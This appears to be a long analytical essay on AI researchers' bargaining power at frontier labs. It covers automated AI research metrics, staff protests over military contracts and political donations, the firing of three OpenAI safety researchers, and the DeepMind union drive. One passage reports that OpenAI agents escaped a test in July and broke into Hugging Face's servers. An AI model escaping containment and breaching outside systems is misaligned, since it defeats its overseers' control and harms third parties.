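OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, predicted in autumn 2025 that the company would have AI capable of an intern's research work by September 2026 and a more advanced automated researcher by March 2028, The Information reported. OpenAI announced in September that it had met the first goal and was making strong progress towards the second. It used "intern" to mean a system that carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

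In November OpenAI published estimates of how often its agents finish researchers' tasks without human help. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports them alongside Anthropic's measure of how much of its AI research and development Claude leads. Claude leads a task when it does most of the work from a broad instruction while a person supervises.

| Measure | Earlier in 2026 | Later in 2026 |
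|---|---|---|
| OpenAI tasks that would take a person 2 to 4 hours | 23% (March) | 46% (October) |
| OpenAI tasks that would take a person 4 to 8 hours | 13% (March) | 35% (October) |
| Anthropic research and development led by Claude | Under 1% (February) | 26% (August) |

AI agents' success rates at least doubled at OpenAI in seven months, although researchers may have learned to pick more suitable tasks. The agents were still uneven, succeeding 79 per cent of the time at monitoring training runs for problems but only 25 per cent at writing the code that serves finished models to users.

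Three times as many hours of agent work need not produce three times as much science, as eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks assessing AI's overall effect on progress at Anthropic. It estimated that the company's models were improving on well-defined tasks at about 1.9 times their earlier pace. METR tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the current speed-up to help from AI and was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain it, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). The 1.9 estimate falls to 1.4 if the comparison includes other labs' models. Outsiders can't fully check METR's reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic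 in October 2026* (2026).

Open-ended research is harder for agents, because nobody can tell them in advance what success would look like. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes an experiment that gave agents the main questions from two unpublished AI papers and thousands of dollars of computing credit. The agents fell short. *Does AI speed up research?* offers an explanation by comparing agents to an apple-picking robot that can reach only the low branches. In March 2026, agents seemed able to find improvements to the best existing algorithms worth about a week of professional labour, but running an agent twice did not yield two weeks' worth.

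OpenAI's staff describe a similar limit, though it is changing. According to The Rundown AI, researchers complained about AI agents' judgement and credited humans with the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra that they discussed. For the later GPT-6.2 Astra, they said Codex, the company's coding agent, had helped produce key insights about pretraining. One researcher had "no confidence" that people would keep their advantage in ideas.

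### Whether researchers' leverage is near its peak

Lovely argues that researchers are working hard to make themselves obsolete. Once AI can do all of AI research, companies will be able to use chips in place of the workers who are now the most expensive and hardest to replace. Some people expected this to happen in 2026. Lovely thought it would take longer but advised researchers to use their leverage while they had it. The Brookings essay, written more than a year earlier, predicted instead that researchers would gain power as the technology did.

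The best reply to Lovely is that partial automation can make the remaining human work more valuable. OpenAI itself expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up more of its researchers' effort and become the main bottlenecks. Suppose agents take over a share *a* of the work in every project. Each researcher can then handle

1 / (1 − *a*)

times as many projects. If *a* is 0.8, that is five times as many. A lab that loses this researcher loses the judgement behind five projects instead of one, so *L* goes up.

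But five times as many projects need roughly five times as many chips. If the lab's computing power only doubles, it can run twice as many projects and needs 40 per cent as many researchers as before (2 × 0.2). The researchers it keeps gain leverage, and the rest lose theirs. When *a* reaches 1, no one on the research staff has any leverage.

Both predictions could come true, for different people or at different times. OpenAI's staff still complain about the judgement of AI agents, and judgement is the skill that makes elite researchers scarce. Agents are more likely to replace engineers who mainly watch training runs or fix broken experiments.

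The staff's collective power may decline before the individual power of star researchers does. A board facing a mass departure like the one OpenAI's staff threatened in 2023 could now ask the few dozen remaining employees to carry on with the help of agents. They might not do it well, but the firm would be better off than without agents, which means a higher *f* in Gehlbach's model of collective bargaining. In the earlier example, organising raised the staff's share by 0.3 and cost them 0.2. If agents raised *f* from 0.1 to 0.35, organising would gain them only 0.175, which is less than the cost. The staff could lose their collective power while labs were still paying record sums for individual researchers.

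Researchers' expectations of being replaced by AI matter even before AI can do their work. Axios reports that some researchers think the time in which their expertise commands a premium is running out. A financial adviser told Axios that clients with a lot of equity often ask what would happen if their lucrative careers changed. A researcher who expects to be replaceable in two years has a reason to speak up now, while the lab still has to listen, and an equally good reason to keep quiet and earn as much as possible before then.

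Labs behave as if they will still need some researchers after March 2028. A researcher who receives a four-year share grant today will still be earning shares in late 2030. But a lab can dismiss researchers before their shares vest, so these grants are a weaker commitment than they seem.

Automation also makes it risky for researchers to accept promises in return for staying. A lab might agree to longer safety tests because it needs the researchers demanding them, then drop the tests once it no longer needs those researchers. DeepMind's ethics board lapsed in a similar way after Google bought the company. Researchers who want a concession to outlast their scarcity would need to make it enforceable by a court or regulator.

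## What staff objections have changed at their own companies

About 3,000 Google employees signed a letter against the company's work on Project Maven, in which the Pentagon used AI to analyse drone footage as part of choosing targets, and several resigned. In response, Google announced in June 2018 that it would not renew the contract, then published principles that ruled out AI for weapons and for surveillance that violated international norms. No court or regulator could enforce these commitments, and Google dropped the restrictions on weapons and surveillance in February 2025, as Nolan (2026) recounts in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*.

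Maven is still the best example of staff persuading an AI company to give up a contract it already had. But the contract was small. Google's managers told employees it was worth about $9 million, at a company that took in more than $130 billion that year, although internal emails later published by journalists showed that Google anticipated as much as $250 million a year. The Pentagon also continued the programme with Palantir, and Lovely notes that Maven later became the Pentagon's way of using Anthropic's models in classified settings. Employees who objected to working on drone targeting themselves succeeded, but those who wanted the military to stop using AI for it did not.

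### Two letters about military AI in 2026

Early in 2026 the Pentagon wanted AI companies to let it use their models for all lawful purposes. Anthropic would not agree without guarantees against mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without human oversight. The Pentagon was meanwhile negotiating with Google and OpenAI.

Staff at those two companies published an open letter, "We Will Not Be Divided", asking their leaders to insist on the same limits. They argued that the Pentagon was using each company's fear that the other would give in, a strategy that "only works if none of us know where the others stand", according to Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026). The organisers verified each signature but let people stay anonymous. Anonymity protected signatories from their managers, but it also kept the managers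 from knowing whom they might lose.

By the evening of Thursday 26 February, just over 40 people at OpenAI and 160 at Google had signed the letter. The next day the Pentagon said it would blacklist Anthropic, and Altman announced a deal to put OpenAI's models on classified systems, The Decoder reported. About 1,000 people eventually signed, but most did so too late to affect OpenAI's decision. More than 100 of Google's AI staff made similar demands in a separate letter to Jeff Dean, then the company's chief scientist, who had already spoken up for Anthropic's position, according to another article in The Decoder. In March, employees of both companies, acting in a personal capacity, backed Anthropic in a court filing, Fortune (2026) reported.

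Employees objected, customers boycotted ChatGPT and at least one senior employee resigned. Altman then apologised for the "sloppy and opportunistic" deal and said OpenAI would renegotiate parts of it, but the company kept the contract. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the legal think tank LawAI, told Nolan that the contract seemed to rule out certain kinds of mass domestic surveillance, although OpenAI had published only a small part of it. Anthropic's app had just become the most downloaded in both the Apple and Android stores, according to Fortune (2026), so OpenAI may have worried more about customers than about staff.

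Google's staff tried again in April, when the company was negotiating its own classified deal. More than 600 of them, including over 20 directors and vice-presidents, asked the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to reject it, according to AFP's *600 Google staff urge CEO to reject classified military AI contract* (2026). They argued that Google couldn't monitor how the military used its models on classified networks, which have no outside connection. According to The Next Web's summary of their case in *Google’s AI researchers told management to refuse classified military work*, this would leave "trust us" as the only safeguard.

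Google signed the agreement anyway. It includes a statement that Google's technology "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but experts told Nolan that the Pentagon has no enforceable duty to respect this. Bullock reads the agreement as also requiring Google to adjust its safety filters if they block lawful government use. Alex Turner, a research scientist at DeepMind, said he had spent two months trying to prevent the deal, which he called "shameful". Google told staff in a memo that it "proudly" works with the American military.

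### Why Google refused in 2026 what it had granted in 2018

A much smaller share of staff signed the April 2026 letter than the Maven letter. About 3,000 people signed the Maven letter when Alphabet employed roughly 85,000, or 3.5 per cent of the workforce. Around 1,000 signed the later letter, or 0.5 per cent of a workforce of nearly 200,000. This share may understate the protest's leverage, since some signatories worked at DeepMind, whose researchers are harder to replace than most Google employees.

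Google had also made it harder for staff to organise. Laura Nolan, a former employee who resigned over Maven, said the company had responded to the Maven protest by closing many internal mailing lists and its internal social network. A DeepMind researcher said many colleagues didn't know about the contract in 2026, or even about the letter against it. Both also thought job cuts had weakened staff. Laura Nolan added that companies were redirecting money into AI, which the companies thought might even replace engineers.

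Refusing had also become riskier. In 2018 it lost Google one contract, but by 2026 Google had seen the Pentagon blacklist Anthropic. OpenAI and xAI had already accepted similar terms and were ready to take the work if Google refused. But Google's attitude had been changing before then. It dropped its weapons pledge a year before the Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic, so fear of the same punishment can't fully explain the change.

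### What part Anthropic's staff played

Anthropic's staff are not known to have petitioned for the company's refusal, though it may resemble the success that Google's staff wanted. Dario Amodei led the resistance himself. Emails released in court show him negotiating over the limits with Emil Michael, a Pentagon undersecretary, according to Constantin's *Anthropic – Pentagon emails reveal the real fight* (2026).

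In November 2024, Anthropic joined Palantir and Amazon in offering its models to American defence and intelligence agencies. Some staff asked whether there were ways to hold anyone accountable, and whether the military might use the tools in operations that killed people. Amodei told them the work was more mundane than that, according to *A 'Vibe Battle' Shattered Pentagon's Tie with Anthropic* (2026), a press report reposted on a blog. The questions are not known to have changed the arrangement.

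When Amodei refused the Pentagon's terms in 2026, employees supported him. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) suggested that this could also help Anthropic recruit idealistic engineers before its stock market listing. Curi reports that researchers later complicated the company's attempts to reach a settlement, but does not say how.

Amodei may have known that signing might drive researchers to leave, in which case staff had no need to petition him. These accounts would also fit if he simply believed what he said. He had warned in January that AI could produce a list of everyone who disagreed with a government. According to a leaked memo that Lovely quotes, the Pentagon offered near the end of the talks to accept Anthropic's existing terms if the company deleted one phrase about "analysis of bulk acquired data". Amodei found this suspicious because the phrase covered the use he feared most.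 His conviction is the simpler explanation, and staff support probably made it easier for him to hold out.

When Anthropic held out, the Pentagon labelled it a "supply chain risk" and told the military and its contractors to stop using its products within six months. By September, 90 per cent of the Pentagon's classified AI workload had moved elsewhere, according to Constantin's *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher* (2026). An appeals court upheld the blacklisting that month, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The judges split two to one, and Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, according to Constantin's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026).

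Anthropic also gained customers and some unexpected sympathy. It had a record number of sign-ups on the Monday after OpenAI's deal. Jack Shanahan, who led Project Maven during the Google protest, called Anthropic's limits "reasonable" and said he had more sympathy for its position than for Google's in 2018, according to Fortune (2026). Even so, Anthropic is the only company in these disputes that knowingly accepted a large loss, and its management made that decision.

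### Greg Brockman's second $25 million

OpenAI's staff had more success in a dispute over election money. Leading the Future is a super PAC, a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited amounts as long as it doesn't coordinate with candidates. It supports candidates who favour the AI industry and campaigns against some who want stricter regulation. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife Anna gave it $25 million in 2025. The committee said the couple would give another $25 million in the first quarter of 2026.

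Some employees saw the donations as an attempt by OpenAI's leaders to block regulation. The company replied in a blog post that no outside political group spoke for it, and Brockman said he had acted in a personal capacity. In June, ten days after the post, he told staff on Slack that he felt "terrible" that the committee had become "so much of a distraction for people here" and that he had no plans to give more. According to Stan (2026), in *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation*, the public learned of this only on 30 September, when the New York Times reported it.

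In *How employees forced OpenAI’s president to back down*, Lovely (2026) credits the staff, citing internal Slack messages. Brockman's own message supports that view, because he mentioned the effect on people at the company. Guardrails Alliance, a rival super PAC that favours stricter safety rules, credited pressure from inside and outside OpenAI, though it had a clear interest in claiming a victory. In *OpenAI President Reportedly Pulls Support From Controversial AI Super PAC*, Yildirim (2026) attributes the decision to "intense backlash", which could have come from staff, the public or both.

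The timing makes the staff's influence hard to measure. The first quarter had already passed without a payment when Brockman wrote to staff. In May he had told an interviewer that he didn't agree with all of the committee's spending, so he may have had doubts of his own. Fearn (2026) reports in *OpenAI Employees Are Funding a Political Fight Against Their Own President* that seven OpenAI employees gave more than $215,000 to Guardrails Alliance. That news came in July, a month after Brockman's message, so the publicity can't have prompted him to write.

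Complying cost OpenAI nothing, and Brockman kept $25 million, a small sum relative to his stake in the company. Leading the Future still had $50 million from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. Staff had persuaded Brockman to stop funding a group that embarrassed his colleagues, which is useful but doesn't show that they could make him change a product.

### OpenAI's support for state regulation

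OpenAI also backed a transparency bill in Illinois and, at the last minute, a bill in California on independent auditing. Researchers and other employees told Curi that they had helped move the company from resisting regulation towards working with state legislators.

OpenAI didn't accept that explanation. A spokesperson told Curi that the company had plenty of internal debate, but that its positions ultimately depended on what its own models could do and how fast they were improving. This is closer to the employees' account than it seems, because researchers see what the technology can do and their managers rely on them to interpret it. The researchers may have changed the company's policy by reporting results, without anyone thinking of it as a protest.

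The other explanation is that public backlash made some regulation look inevitable, so companies wanted to influence the details. A company gives up little by endorsing a bill at the last minute if legislators are likely to pass it anyway. A law also applies to competitors, so accepting an audit requirement doesn't put a company at the disadvantage that adopting the same audits alone might.

Public backlash alone could explain OpenAI's new position, but staff may also have influenced it. Researchers' warnings helped create the backlash, and an executive who fears both voters and resignations may not know which fear mattered more. OpenAI hasn't published records that would show whether its policy team changed its advice after meetings with researchers or after losing votes in state legislatures.

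### The "Right to Warn" letter

In June 2024, thirteen people asked AI companies for something that would apply to every later dispute, which was protection for employees who raise concerns. Eleven were current or former OpenAI employees and two came from Google DeepMind, according to Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*. Their letter, which VentureBeat printed in full, was called "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". The signatories wanted companies to accept four principles:

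- Companies would not use contracts or financial penalties to stop people from criticising them over risks.
- Staff would have an anonymous way to report such concerns to the board, regulators and a qualified independent organisation.
- Companies would support open criticism, provided that it protected trade secrets.
- Companies would not retaliate against someone who made confidential information about risks public after other channels had failed.

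OpenAI had largely met the first demand in May, when it gave up the harshest terms of its exit agreements, so the letter didn't cause that change. In response to the second, the company pointed to its anonymous hotline, and it later published its internal policy for raising concerns. A hotline that the company controls is much weaker than a channel to an independent organisation.

One gap concerned share sales. When later asked whether it could exclude people from tender offers, OpenAI repeated that it had never cancelled anyone's vested equity. But vested shares are worth little to an employee who can't sell them, so this answer left OpenAI some room to apply pressure.

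The fourth principle would have required the largest concession from companies, because their managers would no longer have the final say over which secrets are disclosed. None of the large labs is known to have adopted it in the form the signatories wanted. Platformer complained that the signatories accused their employers of recklessness without offering many details. This weakened their case with the public, but they said confidentiality agreements prevented them from speaking, so they could hardly be expected to list what those agreements cover.

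OpenAI had already dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner that April over a document he had shared with outside researchers, which he said contained nothing sensitive. Earlier, after a major security incident, he had sent the board a memo about protecting the company's secrets from spies, and by his account the personnel department gave him an official warning for it. Mowshowitz thinks the company treated any expression of concern as a threat. OpenAI said his security concerns were not the reason for his dismissal.

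### Dismissals at Google in 2024

Google responded much more harshly to another protest that April than it had in 2018. Employees held sit-ins at its offices in New York and California to oppose a $1.2 billion contract, shared with Amazon, to provide cloud computing to the Israeli government. Google dismissed about 50 people and kept the contract.

Google said that everyone it dismissed had taken part in disruption. The protest's organisers replied that some had only been nearby, and accused Google of retaliation. A company can object to an office occupation without objecting to the protesters' opinions, so the dismissals are not direct evidence of how Google would treat a petition. But they probably made other employees more cautious about doing anything beyond signing one.

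Most of the protesters Google dismissed in 2024 were easier to replace than a researcher who could lead a training run, and the technology industry had been cutting jobs. Their dismissals therefore fit the theory that scarce skills protect people. OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers two years later fits it less well.

### Korbak, Wang and Balesni

News that OpenAI had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni broke on 1 October 2026. The three posted a letter about it on 8 October, and OpenAI answered publicly the next morning. CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026) quotes the company as saying it had parted with them "last week". The Associated Press story of 9 October therefore reported a new exchange about the same dismissals.

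OpenAI first said that the three researchers it fired had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", according to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive Information* (2026). The Wall Street Journal reported that some of the material had allegedly gone to an outside organisation that evaluates AI models. On 9 October OpenAI added that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and that its work required a high degree of trust. It did not say what information the researchers had mishandled.

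Korbak said OpenAI had told him the problem was how he had communicated with METR, the outside evaluator. The company had brought in METR after a group of its AI agents escaped from a test in July and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Korbak replied that talking to METR was his job, as Chan (2026) reports in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*.

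Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems open to monitoring. The three wrote that he had been careful to remove sensitive details before sharing anything. He believed OpenAI had dismissed them "for prioritizing safety over the near-term interests of OpenAI as a corporation". They also feared that the company's comments on the dismissals would discourage others from disagreeing openly.

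All three had warned publicly about AI in September. Balesni had put the chance that AI could kill everyone at more than 10 per cent. Korbak wrote that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did, and "very happy" that he was allowed to say so. Tech Times UK found no reporting that linked these remarks to the dismissals. OpenAI may well have tolerated the criticism and objected only to what the researchers told outsiders. But outside evaluators need information from insiders to check a company's claims, so a strict rule about such contacts can limit scrutiny even if managers apply it in good faith.

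Outsiders can't tell who is right without seeing what the researchers shared and what the rules allowed. OpenAI has legal and commercial reasons to keep the material secret, and the researchers have their reputations to defend. Both accounts could also be partly true, if the three broke a rule that OpenAI would have overlooked had it been less irritated with them.

### Why demand for researchers did not protect their jobs

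Researchers like these could probably find work at another lab or a safety organisation quite easily. In the game between a lab and a researcher, that raises *E*, the value of leaving, but doesn't directly affect *L*, the value to the lab of keeping them. Demand from other employers makes losing a job less painful for a researcher but doesn't make it less likely.

The game also assumes that, other things being equal, a lab prefers to keep the researcher. If managers value someone's work at $20 million but expect that keeping them after a suspected breach would lead to leaks costing $50 million, *L* is minus $30 million, and no outside offer would make the lab want to keep them. If the researchers are right about the motive, managers counted unwelcome scrutiny among the harms of keeping them, whereas if OpenAI is right, managers were weighing ordinary security risks. In both cases, scarcity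 protects a researcher only while managers think the work is worth more than the harm they expect from keeping that person.

So far, the dismissals mainly count against the idea that high demand protects any skilled researcher from being fired, since a lab may not need safety researchers for its next launch. A stronger test would be whether a lab kept the leaders of a major training run after they broke a similar rule for similar reasons. If it did, that would suggest that researchers are protected by their commercial value rather than by expertise in general.

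### Do firms yield mainly where yielding is cheap?

| Staff demand | People involved | Company's response | Cost of complying | Other explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End Project Maven (Google, 2018) | About 3,000 | Did not renew the contract | A small contract and possible later military work | Bad publicity |
| Accept the "Right to Warn" principles (OpenAI and others, 2024) | 13 | OpenAI had already ended most gag clauses; it later published a policy on raising concerns | Low for a hotline; high for letting staff disclose secrets | Press coverage of the exit agreements |
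| End the Israeli cloud contract (Google, 2024) | At least 50 | Kept the contract and dismissed protesters | Its share of $1.2 billion | Google cited disruption of its offices |
| Refuse military surveillance and autonomous weapons (Google and OpenAI, February 2026) | About 1,000 | Both signed contracts; OpenAI reopened some terms | Military business and possible blacklisting | Customer boycotts may explain OpenAI's changes |
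| Refuse classified military work (Google, April 2026) | Over 600, later about 1,000 | Signed the contract | Military business and possible blacklisting | Rivals had already signed |
| Stop Brockman's political donations (OpenAI, 2026) | Unknown | Brockman gave no second $25 million | Nothing for OpenAI | Public criticism and Brockman's own doubts |
| Accept state regulation (OpenAI, 2026) | Unknown | Backed bills in Illinois and California | Disclosure and audits, which rivals would share | Public backlash and faster AI progress |

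After staff objected, companies gave up a small contract, a political donation and some unpopular legal terms, but they kept the large contracts. The size of the concession predicts the result better than the number of people who objected. About 1,000 signatures did not stop the classified deals, while a much smaller group may have helped end Brockman's donations.

But concessions that are easy for a company to make are also weak evidence of staff power, because bad publicity or an executive's second thoughts could be enough to produce them. Concessions that are hard to make would be stronger evidence, but in these cases staff asked for them and didn't get them. The pattern could mean that employees have a little leverage, or that they have almost none and companies sometimes do what employees want for other reasons.

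Google's concession over Maven may have cost it more than $9 million. In October 2018, Google withdrew from bidding for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion, partly because it couldn't be sure the work would fit its new AI principles. It also lacked some of the security certifications, so it might not have won. If the protest did cost Google a real chance at that contract, staff achieved more than the $9 million suggests.

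A promise can also become harder to keep over time. Google's pledge not to build AI for weapons required it to give up less in 2018 than it would have in 2026, when its competitors were signing military contracts. Staff had no way to hold the company to the pledge, and many who had signed the Maven letter had presumably left by 2026.

OpenAI's staff forced out most of the board in November 2023. They had threatened to leave together, and Microsoft had offered them jobs. The people who signed the 2026 military letters apparently made no such threat, so Google didn't have to weigh the contract against losing them.

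## Whether researchers can organise, inside one company and across several

If one of Google's petitioners had threatened to stop working, the company could probably have given the task to a colleague. Similarly, if a cautious company delays a risky model for six months, a rival may release one like it in the meantime. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* compares the labs to players in the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by not cooperating, but both end up worse off than if they had cooperated.

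Suppose two labs can each race or slow down. If both slow down, each gets 3, and if both race, each gets 1. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Racing is better for a lab whatever its rival does, because it yields 4 instead of 3 if the rival slows down and 1 instead of 0 if the rival races. Both therefore race and get 1 each, although they could have had 3 each by slowing down together.

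Staff considering a protest often have an easier problem than labs considering an agreement with each other. Many staff would gladly join a protest that included most of their colleagues, and hold back only because they don't want to go first, so they just need reassurance that others will join. Reassurance isn't enough for the labs, because each would gain by breaking the agreement even if it was sure the other would keep it.

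### The threshold model of collective action

The sociologist Mark Granovetter explained in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978) how two crowds with almost the same opinions can behave in opposite ways. In his model, each person has a threshold, the number of others who must join before they will. Someone with a threshold of zero will act even if no one else has.

In the earlier example, twenty researchers object to a product launch worth $500 million to the lab. Each researcher is worth $30 million, so at least seventeen have to threaten to leave before the lab will give way. Suppose each researcher's threshold is the number of others who must sign a letter threatening to leave before they will sign it too, and the thresholds run from 0 for the first researcher to 19 for the last. The first signs, which is enough for the second. Two signatures are enough for the third, and eventually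 all twenty sign. The lab stands to lose $600 million, so it cancels the launch.

Now suppose the third researcher has just taken out a large mortgage and wants three signatures before signing, instead of two. The first two people sign as before, but no one else does, because everyone else is waiting for at least three signatures. The lab could lose only $60 million, so it goes ahead.

The team that stopped the launch had an average threshold of 9.5, and the team that produced two signatures had an average of 9.55. A survey of staff opinion would show almost no difference between them, so a failed petition is poor evidence that staff are content.

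A shock can restart a stalled protest. If a frightening accident lowers every threshold above zero by one, the first two researchers sign without waiting for anybody. The third and fourth now need two signatures each, so they sign too, and the rest follow. Microsoft's 2023 job offers probably had a similar effect, since they made signing less risky for everyone at once.

Close ties can also help a petition spread. In Granovetter's model, people can give more weight to their friends' actions than to strangers'. Suppose the third researcher is waiting for three signatures but is close to one of the first two signers and counts that signature double. The third researcher then signs, and all twenty people end up signing. But ties can also hold people back, because someone whose friends are all waiting may keep waiting too. Researchers who have changed jobs often have friends at several labs,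 which may help a protest spread between companies.

In this model, a company can also prevent a protest by twenty people by discouraging just the first two or three from signing, or by stopping the others from finding out that those few have signed. Google's dismissals of protesters in 2024 and its closure of internal mailing lists could both have worked this way, whatever the company intended.

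Granovetter's threshold model leaves out people who want the protest to succeed but would rather let others take the risk. They will not sign, however many others do.

### The union drive at Google DeepMind

A union can lower thresholds by letting people join before they have to do anything risky, and by negotiating in everyone's name. In May 2026 members of the Communication Workers Union (CWU) at DeepMind in Britain voted by 98 per cent to ask Google to recognise the CWU and a second union, Unite, which would mean agreeing to negotiate with them on staff's behalf. Nolan (2026) reported in *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts* that recognition would cover about 1,000 staff tied to the London office. Only CWU members voted, so the result doesn't show how many of those 1,000 wanted a union.

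The members wanted Google to stop the American and Israeli militaries from using its AI and to restore the pledge on weapons and surveillance that it had dropped in 2025. They also asked for an independent ethics body and for each employee to have the right to refuse a project on moral grounds. They were not asking for more money. One worker told The National (2026) that managers had ignored two petitions with hundreds of signatures each and had given "non-answers" when staff raised the matter at meetings.

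If Google refused, the organisers were prepared to consider research strikes, in which researchers would quietly hold back improvements to Gemini. Computer Weekly reported that DeepMind staff around the world were considering them, along with in-person protests. Such a strike uses the researchers' scarcity well, because a manager can't easily tell whether someone has failed to find an improvement or has decided not to look for one. But this also makes the strike a weak bargaining tool, because managers who don't know about it will blame the slow progress on bad luck and won't connect it with the military contracts. The strikers would have to announce the strike to bargain with it, and would then lose the protection of secrecy.

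Google first said there had been "no vote to unionize" among its staff in general. On 20 May it declined to recognise the unions voluntarily but offered to meet them through Acas, the public body that mediates British workplace disputes, according to Alliance News' *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks* (2026). The Communication Workers Union presented the same offer as a historic first in *Google AI Workers to Enter Union Recognition Talks* (2026).

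The talks did not settle the matter, and by early December staff were about to vote on recognition. *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026) reports that if more people vote yes than no, the union will negotiate for about 1,200 employees in London. The organisers hope that more than half the office will take part, which would be much better evidence of support than the May vote.

In the meantime Sofia Liguori, a DeepMind researcher who had been part of the union effort, had resigned in protest. She objected that the company's military contracts didn't require enough human oversight of automated decisions to kill. She also made public an employment contract that barred researchers from disparaging DeepMind for life, and the company is now considering changing existing contracts. Employees told Steinhorn that the bad publicity may have made managers more cautious with the organisers.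 If they are right, Liguori's exit strengthened the voice of those who stayed. However, Steinhorn's article is sympathetic to the union and relies mainly on Liguori and two anonymous supporters.

Unions elsewhere at Google may also find it easier to recruit. In November the company agreed to let another union, Prospect, recruit at its British offices after a new law gave unions a right to enter workplaces, according to *Google opens its UK offices to union recruiters* (Stan, 2026).

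### What labour law protects

Winning the vote would not oblige Google to discuss the Pentagon with the union. When a British union gains recognition through the statutory procedure, the employer has to negotiate only about pay, hours and holidays unless the two sides agree on more. DeepMind's lawyers now rely on this limit, according to Steinhorn. They seem to be right about the legal minimum, so the union would have to persuade Google to discuss other subjects, or use its strength in pay talks to make it do so.

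Strikes over ethics may also lack legal protection. British law protects a strike only if it concerns a trade dispute, which must be mainly about matters such as terms of employment, working conditions or the allocation of work. In *BBC v Hearn* (1977), a broadcasting union had threatened to stop the BBC from transmitting the FA Cup final to apartheid South Africa. The Court of Appeal decided that this was not a trade dispute, but Lord Denning, one of the judges, suggested that it might have become one if the union had asked for a contract term that let its members refuse such work.

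The DeepMind staff's demand for a right to refuse projects has that form and is probably their strongest in law. It could still fail, because the House of Lords later warned that a union cannot turn an unrelated dispute into one about employment just by demanding a new clause.

A British union must hold a ballot and give the employer notice before it calls a strike, so a secret research strike could meet neither requirement. Staff who took part without the union's backing could lose the right to claim unfair dismissal. An employer can also withhold pay from people who openly do only part of their job.

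American researchers have some legal protection without a union. The National Labor Relations Act protects employees who act together over their working conditions, but it excludes supervisors and managers, which may rule out many senior researchers who run teams. Its protection is also doubtful when employees object to how a customer uses a product rather than to their own working conditions. American labour law generally doesn't protect employees who refuse part of their work while staying on the payroll, so a lab could probably dismiss staff for a research strike.

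An American company can legally hire permanent replacements for people who strike over pay or conditions, which is a serious threat to most workers. A lab would find it hard to replace a whole pretraining team, so scarcity may give elite researchers a protection that the law doesn't provide.

The law is even less helpful to staff who want to act across several companies. Britain does not protect strikes in support of another employer's workers, and American law restricts unions' ability to strike against one company to put pressure on another. If researchers at DeepMind and OpenAI wanted to strike together, each group would need a dispute with its own employer, so it is much easier for them to sign the same statement.

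### "Pacing the Frontier"

On 28 July 2026, employees of several competing labs published "Pacing the Frontier", the largest such statement so far. They warned that automated AI research might speed up progress "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for deliberately slowing that progress.

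The signatories wanted the option to slow down, with a neutral body to check that every company was following the same rules, but they did not ask any lab to slow down yet. Many of them don't want a pause, according to Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, quoted in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026).

The letter had 1,134 signatures when The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* appeared, and more than 1,200 a day after publication. Willison (2026) gave the total as 1,324 on 2 August in *Open letters about AI development*. Andrew Trask compared the number of signatures from each company on the first evening with the number of LinkedIn users who listed it as their employer. Mowshowitz reproduces his figures in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*.

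| Company | Share of staff who signed | Signatures | Staff on LinkedIn (rounded) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 10% | 546 | 5,600 |
| OpenAI | 3% | 350 | 10,500 |
| Google DeepMind | 2% | 199 | 10,200 |

The totals cover all staff, so the share of researchers who signed was probably higher. Mowshowitz also notes that a much larger share of the best-known people signed.

The mild wording helped attract signatories. Mowshowitz thinks the organisers deliberately said as much as they could without losing important ones. In the threshold model, a weaker demand lowers everyone's threshold, because signatories risk less and commit to less. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that AI could cause human extinction, called the result "softpedaling". He objected that a phrase like "emerging risks" could refer to today's security failures or to the end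 of humanity, so people could sign with very different dangers in mind.

### Staff voice or company policy

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed the letter, as did Jakub Pachocki and Mark Chen, who run research at OpenAI. Both companies officially endorsed it, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company had helped shape its language, according to Axios. Staff at Anthropic and OpenAI who signed were agreeing with their chief executives, so it is hard to see what they were trying to change at their own companies.

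On 4 June, almost eight weeks before the letter, Anthropic had called for a globally coordinated way of pausing AI development, and its endorsement mentioned its own research on the subject. Anthropic employees who signed were therefore supporting a position the company already held. That may explain why its share of signatures was so much higher than the others', though Anthropic also tends to hire people who worry about AI.

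The letter looks more like dissent at Meta, where chief scientist Shengjia Zhao signed it on the same day that Mark Zuckerberg attacked rival labs for talk "overwhelmingly filled with doom". Google had not endorsed the letter as a company either, so the 199 signatories there were taking a slightly greater risk than those at Anthropic.

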